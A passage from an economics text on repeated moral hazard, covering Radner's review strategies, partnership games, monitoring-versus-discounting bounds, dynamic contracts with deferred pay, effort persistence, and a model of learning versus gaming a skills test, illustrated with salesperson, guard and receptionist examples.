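R = (1 − 0.8β)/(0.3β).

The salesperson's rent is 1.04 at β = 0.9 and 0.70 at β = 0.99, and it never falls below 0.67. The guard's rent under the same arrangement fell to 0.02 at β = 0.99. Patience helps the principal much less here because even an honest salesperson loses the job after five weeks on average, which raises the rent much as a risk of closure does.

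The principal could do better by reacting less to each result and more to the total. An agent who works makes about 80 sales in 100 weeks and one who shirks makes about 50, so a shirker would rarely match a worker's total by luck.

### Radner's reviews

Radner used this idea to prove that noise need not cause much inefficiency when both sides are patient. In the main example, effort is the probability of success in each period. Only the agent is risk-averse. The two aim for flat pay and an agreed success rate, â, which both prefer to the one-period contract. To sustain this arrangement, they use what Radner calls a review strategy.

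1. For R periods, the principal pays the flat wage whatever the results.
2. The principal then counts the successes. The agent passes with at least Râ − B of them, where B is a margin for bad luck.
3. After a pass, a new review begins with a clean slate.
4. After a failure, the two sides spend M periods on the one-period contract, and then a new review begins.

Flat pay during reviews removes almost all of the risk that a bonus would put on the agent. The principal must then choose R, B and M so that an honest agent almost always passes and a dishonest one cannot gain much.

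Radner sets the margin B at a constant (taken here as 1) times R^ρ, where R is the number of periods in the review and ρ is between 1/2 and 1. Random variation in an honest agent's total grows in proportion to √R, so the margin grows faster than the variation. Since ρ is below 1, the margin also grows more slowly than the review length, and the slack per period, B/R, goes to zero as R increases.

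Chebyshev's inequality gives the chance of failing. For any random total, the probability of landing more than B below the average is at most the variance divided by B². The number of successes has variance Râ(1 − â), so an honest agent fails with probability at most

Râ(1 − â)/B² = â(1 − â)/R^(2ρ − 1).

With a target success rate of 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the figures are as follows.

| Review length R | Margin B | Slack per period | Bound on honest failure | β at which a reward due at the end keeps 90% of its value |
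|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 0.158 | 6.4% | 0.99895 |
| 1,000 | 63.1 | 0.063 | 4.0% | 0.99989 |
| 10,000 | 251.2 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 0.99999 |

The slack matters more than the failure rate in this example. At R = 100, the slack of 15.8 sales equals the average loss from shirking in 53 of the 100 weeks. At R = 10,000, the slack covers shirking in only about 8% of weeks, but the review period lasts 192 years, too long for a reward at the end to motivate work today.

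Reviews are more practical when results arrive quickly. A call handler who takes 100 calls a day reaches 10,000 calls in 100 working days. If every call is a separate test of effort, the β in the last row of the table corresponds to valuing next year about 0.77 times as much as this year, which is plausible for a real worker.

Choosing ρ involves a tradeoff between the two problems. At R = 100, ρ = 0.9 would cut the failure bound to 0.4% but lower the quota to 17 sales, which even a salesperson who never worked would meet. At ρ = 0.5, the bound would stay at 16% however long the review lasted.

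Chebyshev's inequality also gives a very loose bound, because it holds for any distribution. The true chance that an honest salesperson fails the 100-week review is roughly one in 7,000. A principal who knew the exact odds could set the quota at 72 sales, accept a failure rate of about 2% and halve the slack. Radner's proof still works because it needs only a bound that goes to zero, but this one is too loose for setting an actual quota.

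### Why the agent does not cheat

The penalty has to grow with the length of the review. A salesperson who shirks throughout a review of R weeks saves 1 a week, or R in all. If the agreed arrangement is worth 0.5 a week more to them than the one-period contract, a penalty of M weeks costs them 0.5M. M must therefore be at least 2R, so failing a 100-week review must lead to a penalty of at least 200 weeks. Radner sets M proportional to R for this reason.

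An agent who means to pass the review can fall short of the agreed total by at most about B, which saves very little per period when the review is long. Giving up on passing saves much more, but the agent then loses even more in the penalty phase. The agent's best response is therefore to work nearly as agreed and almost always pass.

An honest agent sometimes fails a review too, which makes the scheme less efficient. With M = 2R, the failure bounds in the table imply that an honest pair spends at most 11% of the time in penalty phases at R = 100 and at most 5% at R = 10,000.

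The principal also needs a reason to keep to the agreement, because in Radner's game no contract binds the principal for more than one period. The principal could stop paying the flat wage partway through a review, and this is most tempting when the agent has met the quota early and can relax. The agent would respond by acting only in their short-run interest for the rest of the review and for a long time afterwards. That threat is enough to keep a patient principal paying the wage.

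Radner proves that for any ε > 0, sufficiently patient players can come within ε of the efficient payoffs. He first chooses a review period long enough to make luck and slack small, and that length then determines the required discount factors. A smaller ε therefore requires a longer review and a more patient agent.

The penalty phase in Radner's result is a return to the one-period contract, so it hurts only an agent who gets more than that from the agreed arrangement. If limited liability already gives the agent a large rent in the one-period contract, Radner's reviews must leave the agent with an even larger payoff. They save the principal the cost of risk and inefficient effort, but they do not recover the rent. To reduce the rent, the principal needs a harsher penalty, such as dismissal.

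### Coasting, giving up and lasting luck

Radner points out that reviews weaken incentives partway through. In the 100-week review, a salesperson needs 65 sales to pass, and one who works every week expects to reach 65 after about 81 weeks. After that, they gain nothing by working. A salesperson with only 30 sales after 70 weeks cannot reach 65, so they have no reason to work either.

Radner expected two changes to raise efficiency. The principal could share the proceeds of sales above the quota, so that an agent who is ahead keeps working. The penalty could also last longer when the shortfall is larger, so that an agent who is behind still gains from each extra sale. Both changes make pay depend partly on results again, which puts a little of the risk back on the agent. Radner did not know whether they would give the best possible arrangement for a given β.

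Reviews also depend on luck averaging out. Radner assumes that conditions in each period are independent of those in every other. The agent may still know more than the principal about each period, for example which customers are likely to buy this week. But if the agent learned at the start that the whole sales territory was poor, and it stayed poor, a longer review would not help, because an honest agent would fail every time. A skill that carries over between periods also violates the independence assumption.

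*On the complexity of repeated principal agent games* (Cho, 1995) shows that simple rules recover almost the whole folk theorem in Radner's game without discounting, with an agent who may work on several projects. Each side reduces the history to a weighted sum of past results and acts according to whether the sum is above a single threshold.

### When nobody can tell who shirked

In a principal-agent game, only the agent's effort is hidden. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows that patience does not fully solve the incentive problem when both sides work and neither can see the other's effort.

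Two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Their venture succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, or with certainty if the sum exceeds 1. Each receives 1 from a success and bears a cost of qa² for effort a. If each maximizes their own payoff, each chooses a = 1/(2q) and earns 3/(4q). If both could commit, each would choose a = 1/q and earn 1/q. At q = 2.8, these payoffs are 0.27 and 0.36.

To get more effort than self-interest alone would produce, the partners must make a failure cost them something in the future. Let k be that future loss to each partner, measured in units of this period's payoff. Each partner then chooses a = (1 + k)/(2q), and the average payoff per period is

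a₁ + a₂ − qa² − (1 − a₁ − a₂)k.

The last term is the value lost by punishing failures that are nobody's fault, and it does not depend on β. More patient partners can create the same loss k with smaller changes in each later period's payoff, but k has to stay the same size and occurs just as often.

At q = 2.8, the efficient effort of 0.36 requires k = 1. The venture still fails 29% of the time, so the partners earn 0.36 − 0.29 = 0.07, far less than the 0.27 they would earn with no agreement. The best they can do is overwork, with each contributing 0.5. Success is then certain, so a failure can only mean that somebody shirked, and honest partners are never punished. They earn 0.30 each, about a third of the way from 0.27 to 0.36. No β below 1 gives them a higher average payoff.

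Without discounting, by contrast, the partners can reach full efficiency, so this case is a poor guide to what partners can achieve when they discount the future even slightly.

Radner and colleagues explain why partnerships differ from the principal-agent case. Anyone whose effort is hidden needs rewards after good results as well as punishments after bad ones. When only the agent's effort is hidden, the principal can fund the agent's reward by taking a smaller share, and can take back the same amount after a bad result. When both partners need a reward at once, neither can fund the other's, so their normal payoffs must stay below the maximum to leave room for it.

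A prisoner's dilemma from Cavounidis and colleagues has the same problem. It has only two public signals, so a bad signal cannot show which player defected, and the players can respond only by destroying surplus. They can gain a little by sometimes defecting, because one player's defection makes the other's easier to detect. This raises the best equal payoff in the patient limit from 1 to about 1.04. But it works only if the players know β exactly, since each must be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

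### How much patience can make up for poor information

The folk theorems do not show how patience and information compare. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, provide an exchange rate. In any equilibrium, a player's average gain from deviating within a period satisfies

gain ≤ √[ β/(1 − β) × detectability × payoff variance ].

Detectability measures how strongly a deviation would change the pattern of results. For each possible result y, let p(y) be its probability if the agent behaves as agreed and p′(y) its probability if the agent deviates. Then

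detectability = Σ p(y) × [(p(y) − p′(y))/p(y)]².

If the only results are success and failure, detectability equals d²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate of an agent who works and d is the drop in that rate if the agent shirks. For the salesperson, it is 0.09/0.16 = 0.56. The cost of risk in the one-period problem depends on the same ratio and can be rewritten as a·c²/(2 × detectability).

Payoff variance measures how much the agent's payoff differs between good and bad periods over the relationship. If the variance is zero, the agent's future never gets better or worse, so it cannot motivate effort.

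Two jobs both have a payoff variance of 1. In the first, shirking lowers the success rate from 50% to 45%, which gives a detectability of 0.01. In the second, shirking lowers it from 50% to 34%, which gives 0.1. An agent with β = 0.99 in the first job can resist a gain from shirking of at most √(99 × 0.01) = 0.995, almost the same as the limit of √(9 × 0.1) = 0.95 for an agent with β = 0.9 in the second. When detectability is ten times lower, 1 − β must therefore be about ten times smaller to deter the same gain. With β = 0.9, an agent in the first job could resist a gain of only 0.3.

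The largest resistible gain grows only with the square root of the value of the future, so raising β from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies the value of the future by 100 but the largest resistible gain by only 10. A principal can create very strong incentives in one period by making the future depend heavily on that period's result, but the future then depends less on the results of other periods. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore bound the average incentive over the relationship rather than the incentive in any one period.

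The proof uses the fact that shirking in a given period does not pay only if the agent's future payoffs vary enough with that period's result. The harder the shirking is to detect, the more they must vary. The required variation adds up across periods, but all of it has to come from actual differences in payoffs between periods, so the variance of those payoffs limits the total. Averaging over periods then gives the bound.

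The variance term also means that near-perfect cooperation, which leaves more surplus because punishment is rare, requires a more patient agent. If an agent's payoff per period must lie between 0 and 2, the variance can be at most 1, which requires a payoff of 0 in half of all periods and 2 in the rest. Suppose the salesperson gains 1 by shirking. With a variance of 1, the bound requires only β ≥ 0.64. If the salesperson instead receives 2 in 95% of periods and 0 in the rest, the variance drops to 0.19 and β must be at least 0.90.

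The bound requires only that the agent respond optimally and that every result be possible whether or not the agent works. It therefore also limits a principal who can commit to any future rule, including one who keeps the results secret. It does not cover the warehouse guard, because a round the guard has walked can never be exposed as skipped.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If results are public, each player's action has its own signal and no result is too rare, then the players can sustain nearly any payoffs better than the one-round outcome once detectability is large enough relative to 1 − β. In one version of their prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation pays 1, an average payoff of 0.9 is impossible if the ratio of detectability to 1 − β is below 2, but their proof that it is possible requires a ratio of about 339. The bound is therefore much more useful for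 ruling out arrangements than for confirming that they will work.

### Shorter periods and pooled results

Checking more often usually doesn't help a principal make better use of patience, even though agents discount next week less than next month. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's analysis of frequent actions, halving the period roughly halves both 1 − β and the information in each period's result, so the ratio of detectability to 1 − β stays about the same. The call handler's case is different because extra calls add new evidence, while splitting a month into weeks only divides the existing evidence.

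Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that partners can gain from learning their results late. Suppose a venture succeeds with probability 0.8 if both partners work and 0.5 if one shirks, and that shirking raises that partner's payoff by 1. If the partners punish themselves after every failure, the punishment must lower each partner's payoff by 1/0.3 = 3.33 to deter shirking. Partners who both work still fail 20% of the time, so they each lose an average of 0.67 a period.

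Now suppose the partners see the results only at the end of each two-period block, and punish only if both periods failed. Shirking once raises the chance of two failures from 0.04 to 0.10, so deterring it takes a punishment of 1/0.06 = 16.7. Partners who never shirk are still punished after 4% of blocks, so they again lose 0.67 on average, but now over two periods.

| Periods per block | Cost of a punishment | Honest partners' loss per period | β needed |
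|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 2,083 | 0.13 | 0.9995 |

*The last column assumes that each partner would lose a net gain of 1 a period if the partnership ended, and ignores discounting within a block.*

One threat deters shirking in every period of the block, just as the same future deterred the guard from sleeping on any night. This works only if the partners don't see the results until the block ends. If they learned that the first period had succeeded, they would know that no punishment could follow, and either could safely shirk in the next. Radner's salesperson likewise coasts only because they know how many sales they have made.

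### Does secrecy help a principal?

Although hiding results helps partners a great deal, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that when the parties are patient, a principal gains little by keeping an agent's record secret until the review. They compare a game in which everyone sees every result with one in which only a principal or mediator does, and ask how quickly the best outcome approaches full efficiency as β approaches 1.

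How much secrecy reduces the lost surplus depends on the shape of the frontier of possible payoffs. If effort can vary smoothly, the frontier is usually curved, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − β with or without secrecy. In standard principal-agent models, secrecy also leaves the leading term of this loss unchanged. If the players choose among a few fixed actions, the frontier has corners and the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(1 − β). Secrecy can reduce this loss further, by a factor of at most about √(−log(1 − β)). This factor rises from 2.1 at β = 0.99 to 3.0 at β = 0.9999, while √(1 − β) falls by a factor of 10.

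A long record of results separates effort from luck better than a short one, but a principal who acts only on long records must use large rewards and punishments to make up for acting rarely. Small adjustments, such as slightly raising or lowering the agent's future pay, can move surplus between principal and agent with little waste. Large ones exhaust the room for such transfers and destroy more surplus. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this loss nearly cancels the benefit of better information.

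Their work therefore also limits the case for Radner's reviews. The best reviews last a number of periods proportional to 1/(1 − β), on the order of 100 at β = 0.99 and 10,000 at β = 0.9999. *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024), an earlier version of the study, shows that when the frontier is curved, reviews lose surplus in proportion to √(1 − β), while small adjustments after every period lose it only in proportion to 1 − β. For a patient agent whose effort can vary smoothly, a principal does better to adjust the agent's prospects a little after each result than to wait for the end of a review.

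Secrecy matters more when the principal cannot make such adjustments. In a 1987 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an agent works for many periods but consumes only once, at the end. The principal can get close to the first best by hiding the results from the agent. An agent who sees each result can adapt to it, which keeps the principal's profit well below that level. The partners above also could not shift surplus between themselves, because nobody knew who deserved it.

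All these comparisons hold for β close to 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky caution that at lower discount factors, details of the job that the rates do not capture can matter more, and they have found large gains from secrecy in some of these games. Their model also leaves out the ordinary benefits of feedback, such as helping an agent improve.

If every result is possible whatever anyone does, and the frontier is curved or has corners, no β below 1 gives full efficiency. In Levin's relational contracts, by contrast, noise does not prevent the first best once β is high enough, because the parties are risk-neutral and can pay each other freely. This makes the frontier a straight line, so payments between them cause no loss, even when they result from bad luck.

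The salesperson's job fits that case if the principal can be trusted to pay. Suppose a sale is worth 5 to the principal. With a discretionary bonus of 3.33 a sale, the principal keeps 4 − 2.67 = 1.33 a week on average, and will honour the bonus if β_P/(1 − β_P) × 1.33 is at least 3.33. That requires a β_P of at least 0.71, so the arrangement depends on the principal's patience rather than the salesperson's. If the bonus is honoured, the salesperson works every week, and loses the bonus but keeps the job when bad luck prevents a sale.

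## Paying later when the principal can commit

The salesperson's discretionary bonus worked only because the principal valued the relationship enough to pay it. Suppose instead that courts enforce any promise about future pay. The principal then has commitment, meaning it can bind itself now to later payments and rules. Its trustworthiness no longer limits what it can promise, but putting risk on the agent is still costly, pay can still fall only so far, and the agent may not want to wait for it.

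### One number for the whole past

A binding contract could make this month's pay depend on every earlier result. Over five years of monthly results, each a sale or no sale, there are more than a billion billion possible histories. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that the principal needs to track only one number, the discounted total satisfaction that the contract still promises the agent. This is the continuation value from the earlier sections, and here it also summarizes past results. The agent decides how hard to work by looking ahead, so two histories that leave the same promised value can lead to the same contract from then on. The principal can therefore treat the long problem as a one-period problem that repeats.

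Take the risk-averse seller from the one-period problem, who makes a sale half the time when working and never otherwise. Pay of x gives satisfaction √(1 + 2x) − 1, and effort costs 1 unit of satisfaction. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the satisfaction from this period's pay with and without a sale, and V⁺ and V⁻ the promised values for next period. A principal who has promised V must meet two conditions:

V = ½(s⁺ + βV⁺) + ½(s⁻ + βV⁻) − 1

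(s⁺ − s⁻) + β(V⁺ − V⁻) ≥ 2.

Under the first condition, current pay plus discounted promises, minus the cost of effort, must equal what the principal owed. The second gives the seller enough incentive to work, with the same spread of 2 as in the one-period contract. For other jobs, the right-hand side is c/d, the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of success.

### Small permanent raises

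The principal can provide the spread of 2 through pay now, through promises, or through a mixture. A risk-averse agent bears a given spread more cheaply when it covers many periods, and the economist William Rogerson found the exact rule in 1985:

1/u′(xₜ) = E[1/u′(xₜ₊₁)].

Here u′(x) is the extra satisfaction from one more unit of money at pay x, so 1/u′(x) is the money needed to provide one more unit of satisfaction. The principal could always withhold one unit of satisfaction today and return 1/β units next period, whatever happens in between, without changing the agent's total discounted satisfaction or incentives. A principal with the same discount factor would save 1/u′(xₜ) today and expect to pay E[1/u′(xₜ₊₁)] next period, measured in today's money. In the cheapest contract no such shift saves money, so these two amounts must be equal.

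The seller's 1/u′ equals 1 plus the satisfaction from pay. Rogerson's rule therefore requires expected satisfaction next period to equal satisfaction now, so each result has to change pay permanently. A permanent gain of g per period is worth g/(1 − β) in total, so a spread of 2 in total satisfaction needs a permanent difference of only 2(1 − β) per period. The seller starts from the first-best pay of 1.5, which gives 1 unit of satisfaction. Each sale permanently raises satisfaction per period by 1 − β, and each period without a sale lowers it by the same amount.

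| β | Pay after a sale in the first period | Pay after no sale | Average cost of risk per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period only | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 | 1.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 0.005 |

At β = 0.95, a permanent pay gap of 0.2 between a sale and no sale gives the agent the same incentive as a one-period bonus of 4. The cost of risk is (1 − β)/2, so halving 1 − β halves the cost.

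These figures assume that the seller cannot quit. One period without a sale lowers the promised value from 0 to −1, which is below the outside option, so a seller who could quit would do so. The figures also ignore the floor on pay, but this matters less. At β = 0.95, pay falls to zero only once failures outnumber sales by twenty. By chance alone, that typically takes around 400 periods, and by then discounting has made the consequences negligible.

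Under Rogerson's rule, the path of average pay depends on the agent's utility function. Hopenhayn and Jarque (2007), in *Moral Hazard and Persistence*, show that average pay rises over time if 1/u′ is concave, as it is for the seller, falls if it is convex, and stays flat if utility is logarithmic. In every case the agent would like to save part of each payment, because uncertainty about future pay makes an extra unit of money worth more next period than now. The contract therefore works as intended only if the principal can prevent or observe saving.

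### Where the promise runs out

Sannikov does the same bookkeeping in continuous time, where output X is effort plus random noise. Promised value V, now an average per unit of time, moves according to

dV = r(V − u(C) + h(A)) dt + rY(dX − A dt),

where C is pay, A is effort and h(A) its cost. The first term is accounting. A promise grows with interest at rate r, and shrinks as the principal pays out more satisfaction than effort uses up. In the second term, dX − A dt is the output that effort does not explain, and Y is how strongly the promise responds to it. The agent raises effort until one more unit costs exactly Y. With the cost function of Sannikov's numerical example, h(a) = 0.4a + a²/2, an effort of 0.5 requires Y = 0.9. At the example's r of 0.1, a unit of unexpected output then moves the promise by only 0.09.

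Through luck, the promise eventually reaches either a lower or an upper limit. At the lower limit, zero, the principal has to stop paying for good, because an agent with any pay still to come could collect it without working. At the upper limit, the agent has become too expensive to motivate. In the seller example, compensating someone for one unit of effort costs 1.5 if they start with no pay, but 5.5 if their pay already gives them 4 units of satisfaction. Once that cost, plus the cost of risk, exceeds what the effort produces, the principal retires the agent on constant pay.

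When the agent's promised value is just above the lower end of its range, the agent is on probation and works for no current pay. Withholding pay raises the promised value as fast as possible, moving it away from the point where a productive job would end.

In Sannikov's model, an agent with a good outside offer quits before the promised future payoff reaches zero. The principal therefore pays less at first and more later, relies more on immediate incentives, and gets less effort at any given wage. A principal who can replace or promote the agent has more valuable ways to end the job, and so can rely more on distant rewards and gets more effort.

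A fixed end date also matters when pay has a floor. In Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026), *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon*, bad luck early in the contract can push the agent's promised value to the floor and end effort too soon. The principal therefore starts with weak incentives and strengthens them as the deadline approaches, when there is less time for bad luck. The principal also initially promises the agent more than the outside option, and the excess grows with the length of the contract. The guard's rent, by contrast, did not depend on how long the job lasted, because the owner needed no buffer against bad luck when inspections never punished honest work.

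### An agent with a bank account

In the models so far, agents consume whatever the principal pays them. In *Optimal Project Management*, Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026) study an agent who can secretly save and borrow at the principal's interest rate r, which is also both parties' discount rate. The agent's effort moves a project forward, but its progress also fluctuates at random. The principal receives a prize b if progress reaches a target and can abandon the project for a smaller salvage value.

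The agent's risk aversion is constant in money terms, so wealth does not affect the willingness to take risks. Hidden effort then has the same effect on the project as a higher cost of effort, with the cost multiplied by

1 + φηrσ²,

where φ is the steepness of effort costs, η the agent's risk aversion and σ² the noise in progress. The discount rate appears because an agent who gains or loses money spreads the change over all future consumption. A loss of 100 lowers consumption by 5 a year at r = 0.05 and by 50 a year at r = 0.5. With φ = σ² = 1 and η = 2, the multiplier is 1.1 at the lower rate and 2 at the higher one. This is the seller's small permanent raise again, except that the agent does the smoothing.

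Bonatti and colleagues prove that moral hazard lowers the project's value by at most φηrσ² times the difference between the prize and the project's first-best value. The loss therefore vanishes as r approaches zero. Part of the reason has little to do with incentives. When delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, the principal can leave the project running until random fluctuations bring it to the target, even with almost no effort. So moral hazard does little harm to very patient parties, but this doesn't show that patience leads to hard work.

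At ordinary levels, a higher discount rate r has two opposing effects on effort. It raises the multiplier, which reduces effort at every stage, but it also makes an early prize more valuable, which raises effort near the target. Effort is therefore always lower at the higher rate close to the point of abandonment, but can be higher or lower near the target. The principal also abandons struggling projects sooner when r is higher.

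The agent's access to credit makes long-term promises unnecessary here. The principal can pay smoothly over time, or pay everything at the end while the agent borrows against it. The principal can also offer a new contract at each moment that covers the cost of effort, a premium for risk and a share of unexpected progress. All three arrangements lead to the same effort and value for both sides, and the last requires neither side to commit. A binding promise of later pay is therefore most useful when the agent can't easily save or borrow. Sannikov warns that his contract would fail if the agent could save in secret.

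### What later results reveal

In these models, later results carry no information about earlier effort, so the principal defers pay to spread risk rather than to gain information. But some effort, such as learning a trade, affects results for years. Hopenhayn and Jarque isolate this effect with an agent who exerts effort only once, at the start. That effort changes the chance of a good result in every later period.

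In their numerical example, effort raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.3. A single result scores only 0.01/0.21 = 0.048 on the last section's measure of detectability, but the score compounds with more results about the same effort. After t results it is (1.048)ᵗ − 1, or about 0.2 after four results and about 10 after a year of weekly ones.

The best contract limits the agent's risk at first and lets pay vary more as evidence about initial effort builds up. With logarithmic utility and four periods, the standard deviation of pay rises from 30% of average pay in the first period to 63% in the fourth. Hopenhayn and Jarque then vary how many periods the initial effort affects, keeping the contract at four periods.

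| Periods in which results depend on the initial effort | Average pay relative to first best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.32 |

If the effect of effort lasts forever and the contract never ends, the principal can get as close as it likes to the first-best cost, whatever the shared discount factor. It pays a constant wage but cuts pay drastically whenever the record so far is more than L times as likely after low effort as after high effort. A higher L makes the punishment harsher but rarer. The extra utility that compensates an honest agent for the risk is less than 1/(L − 1) of the cost of effort, or 1% at L = 101.

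This result requires that the principal can punish the agent without limit. With logarithmic utility, the agent's utility falls without bound as pay approaches zero, so even an impatient agent fears a distant cut if it is deep enough. If a pay floor keeps the agent tolerably well off, the principal can't make up for discounting by threatening deeper cuts.

The effect of the effort must also last. Hopenhayn and Jarque prove that the contract costs more when the effect is weaker in any period. If a fraction γ of the effect survives each period, each result carries roughly γ² times as much information as the one before, because information depends on the square of the difference that effort makes. At γ = 0.8, even an endless series of results carries only about 2.8 times as much information as the first one, so waiting longer soon stops helping.

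### The price of delay

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, weigh this gain in information against the cost of making the agent wait. Waiting is costly if the agent is less patient than the principal or needs the money to keep consumption steady. In an earlier draft, *Only time will tell* (2017), they find that the principal defers pay for less time when the agent has a better outside option, because such an agent must be paid a lot anyway and a large reward can motivate effort even if the evidence behind it is weaker. In a working-paper version, *Only time will tell*, they show that an impatient, risk-neutral agent should be paid only for the best possible performance and on at most two dates. A risk-averse agent should be paid on more dates.

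*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long the principal should wait before paying when the system changes a little each period and is subject to noise. The agent runs the system with high or low effort, and after T periods the principal pays a fixed amount if a statistical test favours high effort. In the paper's applications, a payment of π gives the agent utility √π, and pay cannot be negative.

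A payment T periods away is worth βᵀ√π to the agent today. To keep the reward as strong, √π must grow by 1/βᵀ, so the money itself must grow by 1/β²ᵀ. The principal discounts that money by β_Pᵀ, which multiplies the cost by

(β_P/β²)ᵀ.

Suppose a salesperson can take a training course, at an effort cost of 1, that permanently raises the weekly chance of a sale from 0.5 to 0.8. If the principal could see whether they studied, it could get this effort by paying 1. It can't, so it makes one payment after T weeks if sales reach a target chosen to keep the expected cost low. The example uses Jeong and colleagues' discount factors, 0.995 for the agent and 0.998 for the principal.

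| Weeks | Sales needed | Cost without discounting | Multiplier | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.89 | 1.01 | 8.96 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.75 | 1.08 | 1.89 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| 50 | 34 | 1.03 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 67 | 1.00 | 2.23 | 2.23 |

The cost falls at first because the test gets better at distinguishing a trained salesperson from an untrained one. After about 30 weeks the test improves little, and the multiplier raises the cost again.

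Jeong and colleagues find the same U-shaped curve when a health insurer pays a customer to walk more but sees only her weekly weight measurements. For a 30-year-old woman who weighs 65 kg and could raise her daily steps from 4,550 to 7,150, the insurer's cheapest contract is to wait 80 weeks and then pay $217 if her record passes the test.

They attribute the rising part of the curve to the agent's lower discount factor, but that explains only some of it. Over 80 weeks the multiplier is 1.90, and it would still be 1.49 if the insurer were as impatient as the customer, because β/β² = 1/β is greater than 1. The remaining cost comes from putting the whole reward into one late payment, which is the opposite of Rogerson's smoothing. Spreading the reward over several instalments after the test would reduce this cost. For a risk-neutral agent the multiplier would be (β_P/β)ᵀ, which is 1.27 over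 80 weeks and 1 if both sides were equally patient.

The paper's other application pays a power generator for keeping the grid's frequency stable, and the cheapest contract tests the generator after only 1.8 seconds. This example uses the same discount factors per tenth of a second that the insurance example uses per week. As a result, the generator values money a minute from now at about 5% of its face value. No real company is that impatient, so the 1.8 seconds is an artefact of the chosen discount factors.

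### When the agent is the less patient side

If the agent discounts the future more than the principal does, Rogerson's rule becomes

E[1/u′(xₜ₊₁)] = (β/β_P) × 1/u′(xₜ).

The principal can now gain by paying early, since the agent will give up a lot of later pay for a little more today. With β = 0.9 and β_P = 0.95, the seller's 1/u′ has to fall by about 5% a period on average. Starting from pay of 1.5, the seller would have spent the reward and be working for nothing after about 13 periods, and would leave long before then if able to.

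Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, find that the best contracts for an impatient agent generally alternate between favouring the principal and favouring the agent, even though nothing in the model is random. An earlier version, Zhu and Opp (2014), *Impatience vs. incentives*, explains why. The agent's impatience is a reason to favour the more patient principal in the long run, but the agent also needs long-run rewards as a reason to work. If the agent is impatient enough, no steady arrangement serves both purposes well, so the contract alternates. Zhu and Opp study self-enforcing contracts, where neither side can commit fully, but the agent's impatience favours early pay there just as it does in the seller's binding contract.

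In Sannikov's model, the agent and principal discount at the same rate, and he notes that his result on permanent retirement depends on this. If the agent is less patient than the principal, the best contract may suspend effort temporarily.

### Effort that lasts and recurs

Even a patient agent should sometimes receive the larger reward early. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) considers an investor who gives an entrepreneur a share of the value of a breakthrough. Both want it soon, but the entrepreneur tries too few new approaches because each one is costly. A new approach raises the chance of success in every later period, even if it doesn't succeed at once, so the investor gains most from getting the entrepreneur to explore early. The entrepreneur's share is therefore largest at the start and shrinks over time, unless the parties are also learning how hard the problem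 is.

In most jobs, effort is repeated and its effects last, so promised value is generally no longer a sufficient record of the agent's history. An agent who secretly shirked last year starts this year with less skill than the principal believes, so the same contract gives the agent different incentives. The principal has to rule out combinations of shirking now and working later, which Jarque (2008), in *Repeated Moral Hazard with Effort Persistence*, calls joint deviations.

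Jarque finds a case in which this complication disappears. Results depend on a stock of past effort, a fraction γ of which survives each period, and each unit of effort costs the agent the same amount. Raising the stock by one unit takes one unit of effort now but saves γ units next period, worth βγ today. The net cost is therefore 1 − βγ, and the best pay contract is the same as in an ordinary repeated problem with that cost of effort. At β = γ = 0.8, the cost falls from 1 to 0.36. The equivalence holds only if the agent never needs to run the stock down faster than it fades. It also requires a constant cost of effort, because if extra effort became harder, the agent would care about when to do the work.

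## How skill retention lowers the cost of honest effort

Jarque's discount on effort, 1 − βγ, arises because the agent need not repeat part of this period's work next period. In that model, the agent can get better results only through effort, but many tests can also be gamed. A job applicant can learn the subject or embellish a CV, and a borrower can pay off debts or tidy up an account just before the lender looks. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies how people respond to automated tests in these ways. Retention affects their choice because they keep part of what they learn but usually have to fake a result again each time.

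### Learning and faking

The model by Huang and colleagues has a ladder of tests with several levels. Reaching each level increases true skill, but a single test is enough to show how retention works.

A hotel pays its receptionists a supplement of r = 1 each year they pass a Spanish test with pass mark μ. A receptionist can raise their true skill at a cost of c₊ per point (improvement). They can also memorise leaked answers at a cost of c₋ per point, which raises only the score (gaming). The hotel sees only the score, which is the sum of true skill and memorised points, so it cannot tell the two apart. A year later the receptionist still has a fraction γ of the true skill, but the memorised answers are worthless because the questions have changed.

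Huang and colleagues assume that gaming takes less effort than improvement. Here c₊, for improvement, is 1 and c₋, for gaming, is 0.6. Nobody in the model detects cheating, so the threat of dismissal that kept the guard awake has no effect.

If the hotel tests only once, a receptionist who is one point short of the pass mark can gain that point by learning, which takes 1 unit of effort, or by memorising, which takes 0.6. Both earn the same supplement, so everyone who finds it worthwhile to pass will memorise. A bigger supplement does not help, because it rewards both routes equally and only draws in people who are further from the pass mark. By contrast, a large enough bonus always got the guard to work through the night, because sleeping lowered the chance of getting it. A hotel that tests once would need something besides the supplement, such as a subsidy for language classes, to make learning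 more attractive than memorising.

### The cost of holding up a score

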